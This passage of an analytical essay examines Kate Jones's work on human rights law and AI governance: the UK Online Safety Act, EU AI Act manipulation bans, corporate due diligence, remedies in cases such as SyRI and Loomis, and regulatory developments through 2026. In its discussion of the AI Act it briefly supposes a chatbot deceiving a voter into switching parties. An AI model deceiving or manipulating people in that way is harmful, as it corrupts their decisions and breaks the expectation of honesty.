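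Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta (2021) also examine a human rights approach to moderation. Their title, *A framework of first reference*, suggests a more realistic role for human rights law, as the first place for moderators to look. Jones prefers limits set by governments and overseen by independent bodies. This partly answers the objection, because companies would no longer have to invent the standard, but it also gives governments more say over what people may post.

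### The Online Safety Act

The UK's draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 put such a scheme into legislation. It imposed duties of care on an estimated 24,000 platforms and search services, with Ofcom in charge. In *The U.K. Takes a Stab at Regulating Social Media Platforms*, Jones called it "an overwhelmingly positive development" but criticised the clauses on content that was lawful but harmful to adults. She thought people's true concern about such material was "not that it is said, but that it is spread", and she preferred a House of Lords committee's proposal to require platforms to design their rewards and recommendation systems to reduce the risk of amplifying abuse.

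Index on Censorship applied the same body of law and judged the Online Safety Bill more harshly than Jones did. Its *Legal analysis of the impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2022) presented a senior barrister's opinion that the Bill did not comply with the ECHR's protection of free expression and gave a minister unprecedented powers to restrict speech. Parliament removed the "lawful but harmful" duties for adults before passing the Online Safety Act 2023, which instead requires the largest services to offer adults tools to filter some kinds of content. This requirement is narrower than the design duty Jones favoured.

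She had more success with a proposed offence of foreign interference, which she praised in the EUvsDisinfo interview. John-Hopkins (2026) explains in *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms* that the National Security Act 2023 now criminalises certain coercive, deceptive or otherwise unlawful interference in UK politics. In line with her theory, the offence targets conduct instead of falsehood. But it requires a link to a foreign power, so a British party that ran fake accounts to boost its own support would not commit it.

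### Manipulation under European law since 2025

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general ban on manipulative techniques. The draft Jones discussed in her 2023 paper covered only subliminal techniques that might cause physical or psychological harm. The final ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025, also covers AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

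This ban does not depend on personal data, so it meets Jones's complaint about data protection law. The requirement of significant harm is harder to reconcile with her theory, which treats the manipulation itself as the wrong. If a chatbot deceives a voter into switching between mainstream parties, it has corrupted the decision, but it is hard to say what significant harm the voter has suffered. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but this does not cover her example of a billboard in a shopping street.

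In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Bradshaw and Others v United Kingdom*, in which the applicants said the UK had failed to investigate or protect against Russian interference in its politics. As John-Hopkins recounts, the Court accepted that states may have a duty to act when a hostile state threatens the very essence of free elections, but it found no violation. It allowed the UK a wide margin of appreciation because the effects of disinformation are hard to measure and European states have not agreed on what protection to provide. The Court decided the case under the right to free elections, which gives governments far more latitude than an absolute right would.

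Legal writing on freedom of thought has grown since Jones's 2019 paper. Susie Alegre, whose work she drew on, later co-led a research programme on legitimate influence and unlawful manipulation, which produced the special report *Freedom of Thought*. The human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe published *Think Again* (2025), a study of the right in the age of AI. But the field still has no settled vocabulary. Jones complained in 2020 that it had no shared terms for threats to mental autonomy. The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation told a conference in July that "we still lack the language and concepts" for dealing with life online (*Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation*, 2026).

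## What governments and companies must do, and what happens when AI causes harm

The rights described so far protect people only if someone checks for breaches and someone answers for them. In chapters 5 to 7 of the 2023 paper, Jones sets out who should do this. She bases much of this on the UN Guiding Principles.

### Regulating, buying and supervising

Jones argues that governments "cannot simply wait and see how AI develops". Their duty to protect human rights already applies, even if legislators have not considered a particular technology. They may choose a "smart mix" of binding and voluntary measures, but she doubts that voluntary measures will be enough on their own, because ethical commitments are ambiguous and commercial pressures against them are strong. If a use of AI risks interfering with rights in a clearly disproportionate way, she wants governments to ban or restrict it.

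This argument rules out doing nothing, but it less clearly requires a general AI statute. In July 2022 the UK government announced a non-statutory approach that varied by context, and it could have defended that approach as its own mix of measures. Jones attributes the stronger view, that states must enact binding rules on AI, only to "some".

Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy without waiting for a new law. Jones wants procurement officials to understand what they are buying and to write equality and privacy standards into the contract. The City of Amsterdam already requires suppliers to disclose what data their systems use and how they counteract bias. Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. The *Bridges* judges said that a supplier's commercial secrecy does not excuse a public body from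 its equality duty.

Systems already in use need checking too. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in May 2022 that six of nine algorithms it examined, all used by the Dutch government, failed its requirements on matters such as privacy, bias and governance. Jones suggests that many algorithms designed without regard to human rights may fail in the same way. Nine systems are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a system can fail on governance without having harmed anyone. But the government was already using the six that failed, so it had either missed these problems or accepted them.

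In April 2022 the DRCF, which Jones did not yet lead, reported that auditors lacked agreed standards and often could not get access to the systems, and that too little happened after an audit. Jones therefore wants regulators to supervise companies' human rights work, while courts can still hold companies liable for harm.

### Human rights due diligence

Jones's main demand of companies is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, reducing, tracking and reporting their effects on human rights. The UN Guiding Principles put a policy commitment before it and a remedy after it. For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the whole sequence might look like this:

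1. *Commit.* Senior managers approve and publish a human rights policy.
2. *Find the risks.* Staff work out which rights the software could affect and consult the people concerned, including applicants as well as employers.
3. *Reduce them.* If the software marks down people with gaps in their careers, many of whom are mothers, the company changes it.
4. *Track the results.* The company checks real hiring outcomes to see whether the change worked.
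5. *Report.* It publishes what it found and what it did.
6. *Provide a remedy.* A rejected applicant can complain and get a fresh decision.

Self-improving systems are hard to predict, and Jones adds that an AI system's effects depend on where customers use it. She therefore wants companies to consult widely and keep reviewing their systems. But the developer and the user are often different organisations, and the developer may have no way to pass on its risk assessment.

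Many large companies were already assessing their AI when Jones wrote. She found that their assessments commonly lacked four things:

- *Transparency.* Companies published general statements of intent more readily than the risks they had actually found.
- *Scope.* Some assessments covered only certain issues, such as bias and privacy, and ignored or barely mentioned other rights.
- *Effect.* It was often unclear whether an assessment had changed anything the company did.
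- *Duration.* Many reviews seemed to stop once the company had developed the product.

Jones illustrates these gaps with a few companies' documents and does not measure how common they are. Her most important point is about the effect of assessments, because an assessment that changes nothing can still make a product look respectable. She objects that some companies weigh risks against benefits instead of reducing the risks. For example, Google's principles at the time allowed it to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

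This objection is consistent with her praise for human rights law as a way of balancing interests, because it concerns who does the balancing. A court applying the proportionality test is independent and makes the state justify its actions, whereas a company has a stake in the outcome when it weighs its users' privacy against the value of its own product.

### Technical standards

The committees that write technical standards also make some decisions about rights, even further from public view. In a 2021 paper, Jones, McFadden and colleagues discussed this problem in the EU's draft AI Act. EU product laws usually state their requirements in general terms and leave the details to European standards bodies. If a company follows the official standard, regulators presume that it complies with the law.

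In the earlier example of software that predicts reoffending, someone has to choose which percentage to equalise between the two groups. If the law requires only that developers deal with bias, a standards committee may make that choice. Its members are mostly technical experts, many from the companies that will have to follow the standard, and few voters will hear of the decision.

In their 2022 chapter, Jones, Emily Taylor and Carolina Caeiro made a similar case about "New IP", a proposal from the Chinese company Huawei to redesign the internet's basic protocols. Critics feared the design would help governments control who could connect and what they could send. An engineer might describe such a change as making the network more efficient, even though it affects privacy and freedom of expression. In 2023 Jones recommended human rights training for people who write standards, and a permanent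 forum where they could meet human rights specialists.

### What binds a company when no law does

Companies' responsibility to respect human rights is not legally binding, though Jones's 2023 wording makes this unclear. This matters most in a country with no relevant law, where the hiring-software company could skip all six steps and still sell its product.

The company could still face pressure. A large customer might write human rights terms into its contract, but only the customer, not the rejected applicant, could enforce them. Investors might object, and Jones recommends that they include AI's effects on human rights in their investment metrics. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run national contact points, which hear complaints and offer mediation but cannot order compensation. If the company also sells in the EU, European law applies to it there,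 but that does not help an applicant elsewhere.

None of this gives the applicant a legal claim, so Jones's demands on companies depend on governments turning them into law. *AI regulation and human rights*, a commentary published by Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, sets three conditions for regulation that serves human rights. One is "governance reach", the practical power to enforce rules against the main AI companies. The commentary concludes that none of the three major regulatory regimes genuinely serves human rights.

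### Remedy and the problem of scale

Many sets of AI ethics principles include accountability, but Jones observes that this often means audits or oversight, with no mention of redress. In human rights law, a remedy consists of reparation for the victim, accountability for those responsible, and measures to prevent a repeat.

Victims first have to know who is responsible. One company may build a system, another may adapt it, and a local council may then use it for a purpose neither company planned. Jones says the division of responsibility must be clear at every stage. The UK has not achieved this, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, made up of MPs and peers, found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able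 to prevent harm.

Jones says that victims should also be able to learn how the decision was made and what part AI and people played in it. They may need to see how the developer designed and tested the system, and how it was meant to work compared with how it worked in their case. Even with this information, existing legal tests may not suit decisions made with AI. English judges reviewing an official's decision typically ask whether the official considered the right factors, which is hard to apply to a score based on statistical patterns.

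Jones also warns that complaints systems deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. Suppose a faulty benefits system underpays 200,000 people by £40 each. The total loss is £8 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over £40, and many will never notice. She therefore wants representatives to be able to challenge a whole system on behalf of everyone affected, and ombudsmen and charities to have the resources to help. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposed a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination.

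An individual complaint can occasionally fix a whole system. Jones cites a 2018 case in which a Finnish tribunal ruled on a lender's refusal of credit to one person. The lender had relied on statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, age, first language and area of residence. The tribunal found discrimination and banned the lender from using the method at all. But the complainant knew about the refusal, whereas most people whom a faulty system underpays by a small amount don't know it has happened.

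### SyRI, Houston and Loomis

The case against the Dutch government's SyRI system shows that a group challenge can succeed. SyRI linked personal data held by different public bodies and flagged people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. A coalition that included civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the legislation behind SyRI, and the Hague District Court ruled in its favour in February 2020.

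The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, and it had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. Neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system worked. The court held that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance under Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life, and declared that it had no binding force. The government did not appeal.

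Jones summarises the privacy ruling correctly, but she overstates the judgment when she adds that the court "found that the system was discriminatory" because officials used it only in "problem neighbourhoods". The judges said that using SyRI only in such areas did not by itself make it disproportionate. They saw a risk that it would make biased connections, for example against people on low incomes or from immigrant backgrounds, and said they could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. Jones cites a Human Rights Watch article for the case.

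The correct version suits her argument better. The system's secrecy itself counted against the government, so the claimants did not have to prove that the system discriminated. If they had needed to, the government could have won by continuing to withhold the evidence.

Two US cases dealt with similar secrecy under constitutional law. Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to score teachers and planned to fire those who scored too low. The teachers could not verify or replicate their scores. In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claim that this denied them due process, meaning fair legal procedure. The district then settled and dropped the system, so the case never reached a final judgment.

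Eric Loomis lost a similar argument in Wisconsin in 2016. The judge who sentenced him had consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores if they also considered other factors and the score did not determine the sentence. That condition is hard to enforce, because a judge can sincerely list other factors and still give the score most weight. The case also shows that access to a court does not guarantee the explanation Jones thinks complainants need.

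### What followed, by late 2026

Jones ended the paper with recommendations, which Chatham House also publishes as a separate chapter. She asked governments to consider regulation covering all sectors and to provide oversight and remedies. She asked the UN for a "sister document" on AI to accompany the Guiding Principles. Several later measures resemble her proposals, but not all of them rest on human rights law, and some bind companies more than others.

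| Measure | Does it rest on human rights law? | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes | Only through measures taken by the parties |
| HUDERIA assessment method | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments under the EU AI Act | Yes, through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | Some users of high-risk AI |
| EU due diligence directive | Yes, it lists rights from international treaties | Very large companies, from 2029 |
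| UN guidance on buying and using AI | Yes, through the UN Guiding Principles | No |
| UK's proposed Manchester Compact | Not as announced | No |
| US accord of September 2026 | Not on its reported terms | No, it is voluntary |

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to Jones's position. It requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it has chapters on remedies and risk management. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed in June, bringing the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe.

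A state that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. The convention comes into force roughly three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members (see the reference article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty register showed no date of entry into force for the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

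The convention is weaker on companies than on governments. Each party must address the risks from private AI, but it can choose between applying the convention's obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl, the EU filed a declaration on this point when it ratified. HUDERIA, the accompanying assessment method, was still a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute when Jones wrote. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a version in November 2024. That version covers human rights broadly and includes consultation, a plan for reducing risks and repeat assessments. It therefore deals with most of the gaps Jones found, but its use is voluntary.

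The EU AI Act requires a similar assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, identify who could be harmed, and plan human oversight and complaints procedures. They must also notify a regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change. This improves on the corporate assessments Jones criticised, especially in scope and duration. But most private employers would not have to assess the hiring software described above, although the Act treats such software as high-risk. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027.

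The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turned part of the UN Guiding Principles into law in 2024. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. Early in 2026 the EU raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, postponed compliance to July 2029 and dropped the directive's common rules on civil liability. The directive also largely excludes customers' use of a product, which is where much of AI's harm occurs.

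The UN's expert Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported in June 2025 on how governments and companies should apply the Guiding Principles when they buy and use AI. Its advice is useful but has less authority than the Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed. Twenty-one countries have also made a political commitment by backing a Freedom Online Coalition statement based on international human rights law, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights* (2025).

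The UK still has no general AI law. At least 13 of its regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none is dedicated to AI. A private member's bill to create an AI authority did not get past its first reading in the House of Lords, according to the law firm RPC's *Part 1*.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a bill that would put much of Jones's programme into law. The bill, described in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), would require due diligence throughout the supply chain, ban uses incompatible with human rights, and give a single regulator the power to impose sanctions. The government's response was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained about the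 delay in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) and urged the government to ratify the Council of Europe convention.

The UK government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists the compact's four aims as human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The announcement does not mention human rights or remedies for individuals, but it does address loss of control over AI, which Jones's paper leaves out. Twelve days before the announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for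 growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in UK regulation.

The US accord also focuses on safety. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An outside auditor could help with transparency, but a voluntary commitment gives a person harmed by AI no legal claim.

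### Jones's statements at the DRCF

As chief executive of the DRCF, Jones speaks for a forum of regulators, and her public statements in that role have put much less emphasis on human rights law. In *The AI transition*, a speech to data protection professionals, Jones (2025) listed "equality and human rights" alongside privacy, online safety, consumer protection and competition as areas that AI governance involves. She said the overall goal was to enable innovation and the use of data while protecting privacy. Two months later, in *techUK pro-growth regulation report launch*, Jones (2025) spoke about economic growth and protecting people online without mentioning human rights.

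In the first speech she still warned about companies "manipulating how we think and what we believe". She also urged privacy specialists to apply their experience of impact assessments well beyond data protection, which would help with the narrow scope she had criticised in 2023. On a podcast in October 2025 she explained why regulation is not a barrier to innovation, according to DRCF's *Kate Jones featured on AI Adoption Podcast* (2025). She had made the same argument at Chatham House.

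These statements do not show that Jones has abandoned her earlier position, since her job is to represent the shared priorities of four regulators. At the forum's AI conference in March 2026, she compared AI regulation to a house in which the regulators have their own rooms but maintain the building together. Speakers at the conference also stressed the need to settle who is liable when AI causes harm (DRCF, 2026), a question Jones had asked governments to answer in her 2023 paper.
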